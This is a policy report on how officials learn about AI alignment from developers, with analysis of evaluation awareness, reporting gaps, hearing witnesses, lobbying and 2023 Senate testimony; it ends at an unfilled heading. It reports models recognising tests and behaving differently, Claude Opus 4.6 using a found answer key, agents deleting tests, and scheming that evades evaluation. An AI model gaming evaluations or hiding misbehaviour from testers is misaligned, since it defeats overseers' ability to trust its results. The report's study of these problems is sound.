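# What policymakers learn about AI alignment from the companies that build AI

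## What is alignment progress, and who can report on it?

Alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue the goals and follow the limits that its developers and users intend. This is hard because developers train a modern AI model rather than write its behaviour line by line. They adjust billions or trillions of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well on some measure, which captures only part of what they want. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science guided by over 100 experts, gives the example that training may reward a model for predicting the next word in a text, while the developer wants a product that answers people accurately and helpfully.

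Governments have begun to write rules for AI systems, and officials need some idea of how well alignment work is going to write them sensibly. Many of the people who know most about that work are employed by the companies that build and sell the systems. What officials can learn from these employees depends on what the employees mean by "progress" and whether anyone else can check their claims.

An AI model is aligned when it keeps to the goals and limits its developer intended. For example, a chatbot that helps a student with chemistry homework and refuses to help someone plan a poisoning is aligned if its developer intended both. Misalignment is the failure to keep to those goals and limits, as when a coding agent (a model that can act on a computer by itself) is told to make a program pass its tests and deletes the tests. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose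 models, such as Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. California's SB 53, an act of September 2025, defines a frontier developer more exactly as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Anthropic researchers, for instance, have found signs in a model's internal activity that it was treating a coding exercise as a test, though nothing in its written output showed this. A model's ability to tell a test from real use is called evaluation awareness. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from BrowseComp,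 a standard test of web research, when it inferred which test it was taking, found the answer key and used it.

Researchers disagree about what alignment covers, and this matters when a company reports progress. In one common usage, which *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) labels "task reliability", an AI is aligned if it does what we want, so aligning it amounts to making it better at tasks. A company that uses the word this way can truthfully announce alignment progress whenever it releases a more useful product. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) defines alignment more broadly, as a matter of intended behaviour, goals and values, but adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. Anyone can observe a model's behaviour, but it is much harder to find out whether its goals match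 its good behaviour.

### Four claims that sound alike

A company that says it has made progress on alignment may mean that a model behaved well in tests, that a training method reduced one kind of failure, or that researchers can now explain part of a model's computation. Or it may mean that developers have solved alignment for systems more capable than today's. There is evidence for the first three claims, but even taken together, it does not establish the claim about more capable systems.

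Good behaviour in tests predicts good behaviour in real use only if the model acts the same way in both, and Vishwarupe and colleagues collect evidence that models often do not. Anthropic's interpretability work found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified (a set of programming tasks) and in 16% of a test for destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Written signs are rarer, appearing in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment test of Claude Opus 4.7. These figures come from different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that counting only written signs will miss some of the recognition. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that signs of a test have become one of the inputs that shape behaviour, without claiming that models are aware in any philosophical sense.

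A worked example of theirs gives an idea of the stakes. Suppose a model schemes, meaning that it covertly works against its instructions, in 5% of test runs, and the developer concludes that the rate in real use is below 10%. Write the difference between the two rates as

ED = (rate in tests) − (rate in real use).

If test conditions suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, ED is −0.20, and the rate in real use is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. The developer's claim is then false, although the test appeared to support it. The 20-point figure is hypothetical, and nobody has measured one for a real product.

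More testing of the same kind would not expose the problem. Suppose one model behaves perfectly when a task looks like a test and badly when it looks like ordinary use, while another behaves well half the time in both settings. On an equal mix of the two settings, both models score one half, however many runs the tester averages. The tester can tell them apart only by scoring each setting separately. This is already a practical difficulty. Bengio and colleagues report in the Singapore document that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that its tests of Claude 4.6 could not provide reliable evidence of alignment.

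Tests can also overstate misalignment. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that some of the misalignment in experiments is a performance, in which the model produces the bad behaviour that researchers seem to be looking for. Alarming test results therefore need the same care as reassuring ones. They still establish more than reassuring results do, because they show that the model can produce the bad behaviour under the test conditions.

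There are reasons besides evaluation awareness to treat test results with caution. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite in the safety report, models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. A test also covers only one version of a model. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) describes a recent proof that fixed tests of a model's outputs cannot guarantee its alignment after an update.

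A training method that reduces one failure is a more specific achievement. In the best-known example, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme. Covert behaviour decreased, but the models' awareness of their situation increased. Covert behaviour rose when the experimenters suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test, and fell when they added such reasoning. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models noticing the test. It is unclear how much, and Vishwarupe and colleagues present this explanation only as a possibility.

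Fixes such as "inoculation prompting" can also fail outside the conditions in which researchers tried them, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Developers sometimes use this technique, openly asking for a bad behaviour during training so that the model does not pick it up as a general habit. The paper also gives an example of later training changing a model in ways that matter for safety. During training that aimed only at better capabilities, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned being in a test rose from 2% to over 20%.

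Interpretability is a more promising way to look past surface behaviour, and it has produced some of the strongest evidence against taking test scores at face value. In one Anthropic experiment, a model showed almost no misalignment in tests, but it misbehaved more when researchers damped the internal activity associated with recognising a test. However, interpretability methods rest on large simplifying assumptions and explain only parts of a model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that wrong or incomplete explanations can create false confidence, and that the resources needed to explain models may grow faster than the models' capabilities. Finding a fault in the part of a model that researchers can read is informative, but finding none there does not rule out faults in the rest.

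The claim about more capable systems differs because it concerns models that nobody has yet tested. To support it, a company would need to give some reason to think that its methods will keep working as capabilities grow, even in models that recognise tests better than current ones do. Bengio and colleagues write in the safety report that it is unclear whether current safeguards will be effective enough for more capable systems, and that computer scientists cannot yet give "robust, quantifiable assurances" against specific harmful behaviours. The question becomes more pressing as developers use their best models to help build and align the next ones. The methods may still work. The same report finds that AI systems are, on the whole, becoming more reliable and trustworthy, which is a reason for some optimism about the near future but is weak evidence about what comes after it.

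### Who holds the evidence

An official who wanted to sort these claims for a particular company would quickly run into missing information. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, describe an "information deficit" between industry and government and set out what developers could report to reduce it. The list doubles as an inventory of what outsiders do not normally see. It includes:

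- plans for current and upcoming training runs, with the data, the computing power and the reward functions (the formulas that score a model during training);
- results of internal safety tests;
- incidents, and near misses that caused no harm;
- detailed accounts of alignment techniques, and of occasions when internal safety procedures did not work or staff did not adopt them.

Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind and two co-authors were employed there, so the diagnosis comes partly from inside the company.

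Outsiders can study released models, published papers and failures that happen in public. The record of those failures is incomplete. Kolt and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database, with more than 2,000 reports, covers only tangible harms from systems already in use, so a failure that staff caught inside a company would never appear there. Leading companies also have internal models more capable than the ones they sell. Outsiders cannot test these internal models, which bear most directly on whether alignment methods hold up as capabilities grow. A university cannot simply build its own, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

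Failed experiments are probably the hardest part of the record to recover. Suppose a company tries ten ways of reducing deception and publishes the two that worked. Both papers may be accurate, but a reader still cannot tell whether the company tried two methods or ten. An official would want to know the success rate when judging whether the field is close to a solution.

Access to a model narrows the gap between companies and outsiders but does not close it. Independent researchers can run their own experiments on models with freely downloadable weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and these models have improved. But *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven sources of asymmetry, including documentation, computing power and the logs of how people use a system after release. These logs are the main record of how a system behaves outside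 tests.

Companies have reasons to withhold this material, some of them legitimate. Kolt and colleagues list the need to protect intellectual property and the risks of reputational damage, legal liability and competitors not disclosing in return. They add that a duty to report test results could discourage companies from testing rigorously. Developers may also report inaccurately, by mistake or on purpose.

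Regulators in other industries deal with similar problems by examining the technology themselves. Aviation authorities, for example, can carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology. American officials had a weaker power over AI when Kolt and colleagues were writing, because an executive order from President Biden required companies to share safety test results with the federal government. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, President Trump scrapped that requirement. California has since restored some reporting through SB 53, which requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The act exempts these reports from public records law, so they may inform state officials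 without helping anyone outside government to check them.

### How the information travels

Officials learn everything else through channels that developers largely control, and the consequences for a company that gets something wrong vary considerably by channel.

| Channel | Main audience | Legal exposure for a false statement | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn testimony | Legislators, press, public | Perjury, for a knowing falsehood on a material fact | They can read the transcript, but seldom see the evidence behind it |
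| Private briefing | Officials in the room | A knowing, material falsehood to a US federal agency is a crime even without an oath | Usually not, as there may be no public record |
| Executive's essay | Public, officials, investors | Light; depends on whether it counts as a company statement | The argument, yes; unpublished evidence, no |
| Research post | Researchers, press | Light, with SB 53 applying to claims about catastrophic risk | Partly, if the experiment uses a model that others can get |
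| System card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) | Customers, researchers, regulators | SB 53, for claims about catastrophic risk | Partly: they can test the released model, but not repeat internal tests |
| S-1 (the filing before a first public sale of shares) | Investors, securities regulator | Heavy: investors can sue over material misstatements and omissions | Regulators review the disclosure, but do not rerun the safety tests |

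Executives can be held liable mostly for statements of fact, and much of what they say about alignment is forecast. A witness who tells a committee that the problem looks solvable within a few years is giving an opinion, and perjury law rarely applies to an opinion unless someone can prove that the witness did not hold it. Congress also does not put every witness under oath, and perjury law does not cover unsworn testimony.

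SB 53 reaches further in one respect, because its ban on materially false or misleading statements is not limited to one kind of document. It covers statements about catastrophic risk, which the act defines as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident of certain types. One of those types is a model evading its developer's control, so some alignment claims fall within the ban. A false claim that a new model flatters its users less would probably fall outside it. The act also exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, which protects honest mistakes and many sincere but optimistic claims.

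System cards contain the most technical detail of any document officials are likely to see. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and a system card can serve as that report. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer writes the summary and may redact it to protect trade secrets or security, though it must describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

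The S-1 is a recent addition to this list. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026, and the public version followed in October. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that "misaligned behavior" is among them. Companies going public commonly list many risks, partly because leaving one out can be costly later. A listed risk is good evidence that the company and its lawyers thought it worth disclosing to investors, but much weaker evidence of how likely the harm is or whether the company's alignment methods have made it less likely.

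## How far do officials rely on developers for this information?

Companies hold much of the evidence about alignment. Officials could rely on them by listening mainly to developers, or by listening to many people whose evidence originally came from developers. Studies of congressional hearings give little support to the claim that developers do most of the talking. There is better, though indirect, evidence that a few companies produce much of the research that other advisers use.

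### Who testifies about AI

Witness lists are public, so hearings are the easiest place to check whom officials listen to. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six "Oversight of AI" hearings, which a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted the witnesses by affiliation and coded their testimony by theme. She found that industry witnesses repeatedly said that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies promote the country's values by building it, and that senators took up these ideas.

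Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, with "ten of sixteen participants" coming from it. Her appendix lists 21 witnesses, and the number from industry depends on who is counted as industry.

| Who counts as industry | Witnesses, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Serving executives of OpenAI and Anthropic | 2 |
| Everyone whose only label is "tech industry" | 8 |
| Those eight, plus two academics who also have an industry label (Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio) | 10 |
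| Those ten, plus Margaret Mitchell, labelled as both an AI ethics researcher and industry | 11 |
| Those eleven, plus two people labelled as formerly in industry | 13 |

Ten is therefore a defensible count of industry witnesses, but there were 21 witnesses in all, and Leach does not explain her total of sixteen. The first five hearings had 17 witnesses, ten of them with an industry label, so she may have written the sentence before adding the sixth hearing and miscounted by one, though this is a guess. Industry's share was between 38% and 62%, which is large but not overwhelming. The higher figures also depend on some debatable labels, such as counting Bengio as industry even though he had signed a 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems.

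Frontier developers made up a much smaller share of the witnesses. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were the only serving executives from companies that were clearly frontier developers, though a broader definition would add Brad Smith of Microsoft. Three of the other industry witnesses ran smaller companies and testified about election deepfakes. The final hearing was for insiders, and its witnesses included William Saunders, who had left OpenAI's technical staff, so senators could learn about the company from him rather than from the company itself.

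Leach finds that senators often dropped the qualifications in industry testimony and spoke as though the claims had been proven. At the first hearing, for example, Altman said that OpenAI hoped to build tools that would one day help with climate change and cancer, but that its current systems could not do this. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without mentioning that caveat.

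This would be worrying if it also happened with alignment, where a qualification such as "in our tests" can change what a result means. However, Leach's finding concerns AI's benefits, and she does not test whether senators treated claims about alignment the same way. She also supports her finding with examples and does not count how often senators kept or dropped a caveat.

It is also hard to tell who influenced whom. Leach notes that Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor as William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, who said that the AI genie was already out of the bottle. But Booker used it at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have taken it from Dally's testimony. Extravagant claims also came from outside the companies. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor whom Leach labels as purely academic, estimated the cash value of artificial general intelligence (roughly,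 AI that could do most of what people can) at $14 quadrillion or more.

Six hearings are a small sample. Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) describes an industry group's analysis of 28 AI hearings from 2023 alone. The first witness at one of that year's hearings, found in the House Science Committee's *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (2023), was Elham Tabassi of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that develops technical standards. Another House hearing, transcribed in Tech Policy Press' *House Hearing on AI Advancing Innovation in the National Interest*, included witnesses from Harvard and from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as well as a venture capitalist and the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

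British committees have also heard from experts outside the AI companies. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee began its investigation of AI and the workforce by hearing from two academics, Neil Lawrence and Wendy Hall, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights began its AI inquiry with experts from universities and non-governmental organisations.

Some of these witnesses warn legislators against depending on companies. Aleksander Mądry, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Congress in 2023 that it "cannot abdicate AI to Big Tech", as Courthouse News reported. His testimony was independent when he gave it, but he joined OpenAI later that year, an example of how academic witnesses and company researchers come from the same small group of experts.

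### What committees want from witnesses

Congressional committees heard from companies long before AI became an issue. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018. Federal officials were the largest group, at 25%. Corporations supplied 9% of witnesses and trade associations 6%, while universities and think tanks together supplied 8%.

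Leach's hearings look unusual compared with these figures. At least eight of her 21 witnesses came from companies and none came from a federal agency. The only serving government witness was New Hampshire's secretary of state. The two studies classify witnesses differently and 21 is a small number, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the absence of federal witnesses is notable because, outside industry, they are the group that most often gives Congress technical information.

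Ban and colleagues compared what different witnesses contribute by counting words associated with analysis in House transcripts. Federal officials and researchers used the highest proportion of such words, and individual citizens and religious groups used the lowest. The differences are modest. In a typical testimony of about 1,900 words, a federal official would use around 32 more of these words than a citizen. The method measures only how analytical someone sounds, so a confident technical claim would score well even if it was wrong.

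The mix of witnesses also depends on the stage of the legislative process. When a House committee is exploring an issue without a bill, it invites relatively more federal officials, researchers and corporations. Once it is considering a bill, it invites more witnesses overall, and larger shares of them come from labour unions, trade associations and membership groups. Ban and colleagues' explanation is that a committee chair who has not yet taken a position can use expert advice on what to do, whereas a chair with a bill needs to know who will support it and whom it will affect.

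The AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 were mostly exploratory, so companies and academics would probably have featured heavily even if developers had no special influence over legislators.

Party politics also affects who gets invited. When the president's party did not control the House, federal officials' share of invitations fell by 2.6 percentage points, while the share going to people from universities and think tanks rose by about two points. Committees seem to avoid experts who answer to a president from the other party and to replace some of them with outside researchers.

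The study's most relevant result for AI concerns the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. A new Republican majority abolished the office in 1995. Ban and colleagues found that, in the two House committees that had used the office most, the share of witnesses from universities and think tanks then fell by at least 24% from its earlier average. They suggest that committees had needed the office's staff to identify good experts and make sense of their disagreements. The affected group had only two committees, so other changes in them could account for some of the fall. But the explanation is plausible, because a legislator who knows little about a field will struggle to find the people best placed to challenge a company's account of it.

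Congress still has other sources of advice. A Belfer Center paper calls it one of the most advised bodies in the world, citing the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the National Academies. The science and technology team that the GAO set up in 2019 has grown from 49 staff to more than 100, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but did not fully replace the old office.

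Many congressional staff were not fully satisfied with their access to expertise even before AI became a major issue. In a 2016 survey that the Brennan Center cites, 81% of senior staffers said access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise was very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with what they had.

Some European governments have kept or built more capacity. As Transformer notes, Germany never abolished its equivalent of the Office of Technology Assessment and was among the first countries to publish a parliamentary study of generative AI, six months after ChatGPT's release. The UK exempts its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits so that it can compete for technical staff.

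### Where the research comes from

An adviser who has never worked for a developer may still depend on developers' research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability, drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. Each paper had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or one of six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). The total of 9,439 may count the safety papers twice, since it is the sum of those 1,178 papers and the 8,261 listed under "All Generative AI" in the study's breakdown.

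The universities produced about twice as many safety and reliability papers as the companies, 795 against 383, but other researchers cited the companies' work much more. Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among institutions by their share of its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. On this basis, company papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. For safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities, mainly because of their work on alignment and testing models.

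This is good evidence that a few companies produce a large part of the influential research on alignment. Their share of all such research cannot be calculated from this comparison, which leaves out independent research organisations, government institutes and every other university. Including these would raise the total from outside the companies but would not change how Anthropic compares with, say, Stanford. Other gaps in the data lower the companies' totals. The citation counts omit an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, and Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's website as they did for Anthropic and OpenAI.

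A more serious limitation is that citations show what researchers use, and officials may read quite different things, such as system cards, which Strauss and colleagues exclude. Citations in government reports would measure more directly what reaches officials. Still, the study makes it likely that a professor who briefs a committee on alignment will describe some experiments that developers ran. Asking an academic for a second opinion is worthwhile because an academic can point out weaknesses in those experiments that the company has no reason to dwell on, but it does not provide a second set of evidence.

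Company and university papers both offer little to an official who wants to know how AI systems behave once people are using them. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers mentioned medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion or the other high-risk subjects that Strauss and colleagues searched for. They argue that companies have commercial reasons not to publish on such problems and that outside researchers lack the usage logs to study them.

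### Briefings, dinners and lobbyists

Much of the contact between companies and officials happens outside hearings. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff come to him because their bosses want to "do something on AI" but have given them no further direction. Transformer reports that company-sponsored briefings fill this gap and inevitably carry messages that suit the companies. That expectation is reasonable but hard to test without a record of what the companies said.

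Think tanks can also put officials in touch with developers. Hammond's organisation trains congressional staff in AI policy and co-sponsors a network for senior policymakers that offers dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Other programmes place technologists in congressional offices. Critics say these fellowships too often have links to the technology industry, though Kosar considers them broadly positive. Someone who counted only the organisations that officials deal with would record these think tanks and fellowships as independent sources, even where companies supplied much of the content.

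The British government also meets AI firms regularly to discuss potential risks, according to the minister Kanishka Narayan in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). When asked about the planned AI bill a few weeks later, he listed academics and civil society groups alongside companies among those the government consults (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). At an earlier UK Parliament hearing, a government witness said the government had brought in a "huge range of experts" from industry. Hiring from industry makes officials less dependent on company briefings, although the new staff may bring some of their former employers' assumptions.

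Baroness Stowell, who chaired a House of Lords committee on digital policy, has questioned what companies say about AI's dangers. Research Live (2024) reported her warning that some technology firms were making exaggerated predictions of an AI apocalypse, which she feared could lead the government to adopt rules that shut out smaller competitors.

Lobbying is easier to count, because US law requires lobbyists to disclose their clients and the issues they work on. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) found that 3,570 federal lobbyists, 26% of the total, reported working on AI issues in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. Many of them have several clients, so *Generative Influence* also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 6,110 pairings in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed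 by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

Tanglis and O'Grady wrote the study for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants much stricter AI regulation, and they argue that the surge in lobbying has held back federal rules. The counts come from official filings and do not depend on that view, but they do not prove that lobbying was the cause, since Congress could have failed to act for other reasons.

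The counts also provide little evidence about who informs officials on alignment. They include anyone who mentioned AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles in a filing, and most of these lobbyists work on many other issues. The largest clients include Walmart and the American Hospital Association but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Transformer reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, compared with $26 million for Meta and $16.5 million for Google, but these sums cover every subject on which the companies lobbied. The filings do not record what lobbyists told officials, so they cannot show whether alignment came up.

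### What officials say about their sources

The most direct way to find out would be to ask officials where they learned what they know. The closest result comes from a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff by Penta Group, a consultancy, described in Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). In the survey, 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier, which put AI tools roughly level with experts and web searches. Six in ten said they used AI at least once a day, most often for background research. The survey covered policy issues in general, so it does not show how many officials ask a chatbot about AI safety, or whether they believe the answer.

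Other surveys record officials' opinions or their confidence in their understanding of AI. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports a YouGov poll in which 23% of British members of Parliament felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* describes a survey in which 57% of congressional aides favoured a mix of federal and state rules.

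Another survey, reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, asked national security professionals about AI timelines and the chance of losing control of advanced systems. Its 111 respondents included former senior officials and retired generals. Tkeshelashvili (2026) acknowledges in *AI and the Future of National Security* that the Future of Life Institute supported the work. The Future of Life Institute also organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it has a position on the survey's questions.

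None of these results measures how far officials depend on developers for what they know about alignment, and all of them are American or British. A useful survey would have to ask about specific beliefs. For example, it could ask a legislator's staff whether they think developers can reliably detect deception in a model, who told them so, and what evidence that person gave. Only asking officials to name the sources they trust would miss cases in which a trusted academic was passing on a company's findings.

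The growing use of chatbots makes the question harder to answer. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Congress’s newest staffer* (2026) describes Senator Tommy Tuberville asking ChatGPT about Medicare, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, who has proposed stricter laws for technology companies, using it to look up demographic information. If they asked it about alignment, the answer would come from a developer's product, but it might draw mostly on independent research or on the company's critics. An official could reasonably call that looking something up, and would probably not think of it as hearing from OpenAI.

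## What have company executives told legislators about alignment?

Executives who testified in 2023 described their alignment research to legislators, admitted in general terms that their methods were imperfect, and asked for laws on testing. Very little of what they said would let legislators judge how well the research was going.

Sam Altman was the first head of a leading AI company to testify after ChatGPT's release. On 16 May 2023 he appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. He began by describing OpenAI's structure, products and safety work, and said the company had held back GPT-4 for more than six months for safety reasons, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls for increased AI regulation in Senate hearing* (2023). Delaying a release costs a company money, so the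 wait is some evidence that OpenAI took safety seriously. It is weak evidence about alignment, because legislators cannot tell from the length of a testing period what the testers found, or whether their fixes would work on a more capable model.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), the official record, shows that the hearing came closest to alignment when Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. After Marcus pointed out that Altman had not yet named his worst fear, Altman said he feared that the industry would do significant harm to the world. He did not explain how, or what OpenAI could do to prevent it.

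Altman was more specific about the law he wanted. He proposed a new agency to license the most capable models, independent audits, and safety standards that would include testing whether a model could copy itself out of its developer's control. The next day, a response from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, highlighted his support for licensing (CNAS, 2023). A licensing agency could have given officials their own evidence about alignment if someone knew how to test for it.

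### Three witnesses on the same afternoon

Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July 2023, alongside Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. All three were under oath. Because they described the same technology to the same senators, a reader can see what the two academics added to the executive's account.

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) divided the risks of AI into three periods. Short-term risks, such as bias and misinformation, were already present. Medium-term risks, two to three years away, came mostly from people misusing AI, above all to make biological weapons. Long-term risks would arise as AI systems became more autonomous and harder to control. He asked the senators to focus on the medium term. The research he described at greatest length was a six-month study of biological misuse that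 Anthropic conducted with outside experts.

He said little about the long-term risks, where alignment matters most. He called them "at least potentially real" and wrote that Anthropic's interpretability work was designed to "someday help" with them. Because they were abstract and distant, he thought it might be best to approach them indirectly, by dealing with nearer risks as practice. The word "alignment" appears in his written testimony only in the name of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that was developing tests.

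The emphasis on biological misuse meant that senators learned more about it than about whether Anthropic could control the systems it hoped to build. There is a reasonable case for this emphasis, because a legislator can write a rule about screening a model for dangerous biological knowledge more easily than a rule about a future system's goals.

Amodei's most candid remark about control is in a sub-point of his written policy recommendations. He wrote that, given "the current difficulty of controlling AI systems even where safety is prioritized", strict testing standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary. A senator who relied on his opening remarks would have missed this and heard the vaguer statement that Anthropic's measures were "far from perfect".

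Bengio was much blunter in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023). He wrote that the alignment problem "is unsolved" and that no advanced AI system was demonstrably safe against loss of human control. He compared giving an AI a goal to writing a contract. No contract can cover every circumstance, so a contractor can follow its wording while defeating its purpose. An AI system can do the same with its goal, and a more capable system will find more loopholes. People usually close loopholes after someone has exploited them, but Bengio argued that this could be too late with a superhuman AI, and that there may be only a few chances to get alignment right.

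Another reason for concern, according to *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), is that developers do not know what goals their models have. Language models learn by imitating human writing, and people write to achieve things, such as winning an argument or selling a product. A model may learn these aims along with the writing. Russell's example was a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot spent pages telling a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife. He thought something in the exchange had triggered one of these aims, but he could not confirm it because nobody understood the model's internal workings well enough.

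Russell's written testimony is also less encouraging about two of the methods that Amodei put forward, constitutional AI and interpretability. In constitutional AI, developers write a set of principles and the model judges its own draft answers against them during training. Amodei told the senators that Anthropic had become "better and better" at getting its model to follow the principles over the previous six months. He added that the method was not perfect and that the model would not necessarily follow a principle just because it was written down. He gave no figures, so the senators could not tell how often the model broke its principles. Russell noted in a footnote that the model's judgements of its own answers were not guaranteed to match people's judgements.

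Amodei described Anthropic's interpretability research as "foundational", while Russell wrote that the internals of these systems were largely impossible to understand, despite hundreds of papers on the subject. Both descriptions can be accurate, because research can be foundational before it explains much. However, Amodei did not say how much of a model Anthropic could explain, and only Russell gave the senators any indication that it was close to nothing.

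The academics' claims also need checking. Russell wrote that there was no way to find out what objectives a language model had formed. This was defensible in 2023 but is too strong now, because researchers have found internal signs of some of the things that models track, including whether they are being tested. Bengio told the subcommittee that good regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100". He attributed the figure to his own calculations, which he did not present. It was more precise than any claim Amodei made about alignment, but the senators could check it no more easily.

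Both professors also made recommendations that would favour their own research programmes. Russell prefers AI designs that come with mathematical guarantees, and he argued for rules that would push companies towards them. Bengio wanted spending on safety to match spending on making AI more capable. These interests are weaker than a chief executive's stake in his company, but they are a reason not to treat either man as neutral.

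The witnesses were closer on the main point than their written testimony suggests. Russell told the subcommittee that he agreed with the others that "we haven't solved the problem yet", and Amodei did not object. Amodei, whose main proposal was more testing, also predicted that developers would at some point run their tests, conclude that a model was safe and turn out to be wrong, perhaps repeatedly.

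### What each witness wanted Congress to do

Amodei asked for a law requiring new models to pass safety tests during development and before release, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology in charge. He also wanted public funding for research on testing, which he said was in its infancy, and better security for chips and models. Bengio wanted licences for developers, independent audits and a ban on powerful systems that were not convincingly safe. Russell wanted a regulatory agency that could take a system off the market if it broke certain rules, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon, until the company could show that the violation would not happen again.

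These proposals overlap, but they assign the burden of proof differently. If nobody knows how to test for alignment, a misaligned model could pass the tests Amodei wanted, because regulators can require only tests that exist. Under Bengio's ban, the lack of good tests would count against the developer, who would have to make a convincing case for safety before going ahead. Russell's recall power would do little to prevent the first violation, but it would give companies a strong financial reason to understand their own systems.

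Amodei knew that tests could fail, and he also supported a power to recall or modify systems. But near the end of the hearing he compared AI models to cars and aeroplanes and said that once officials could measure the benefits and dangers of each machine, "I feel it's all going to work out well". This does not follow, because a test can find a dangerous tendency without giving anyone a way to remove it. He dealt with this possibility better in his written testimony, where he accepted that development might have to slow down while companies looked for a solution.

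Anthropic also had a commercial interest in one of Amodei's arguments. He wrote that the best ways to reduce the risks of powerful AI often involve powerful AI, so a company at the frontier is well placed to develop them. This may be true, and some alignment problems probably appear only in the most capable models. But a company that warns about those models would also need this argument to justify continuing to build them, and neither professor had an equivalent reason to make it.

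### What the senators asked

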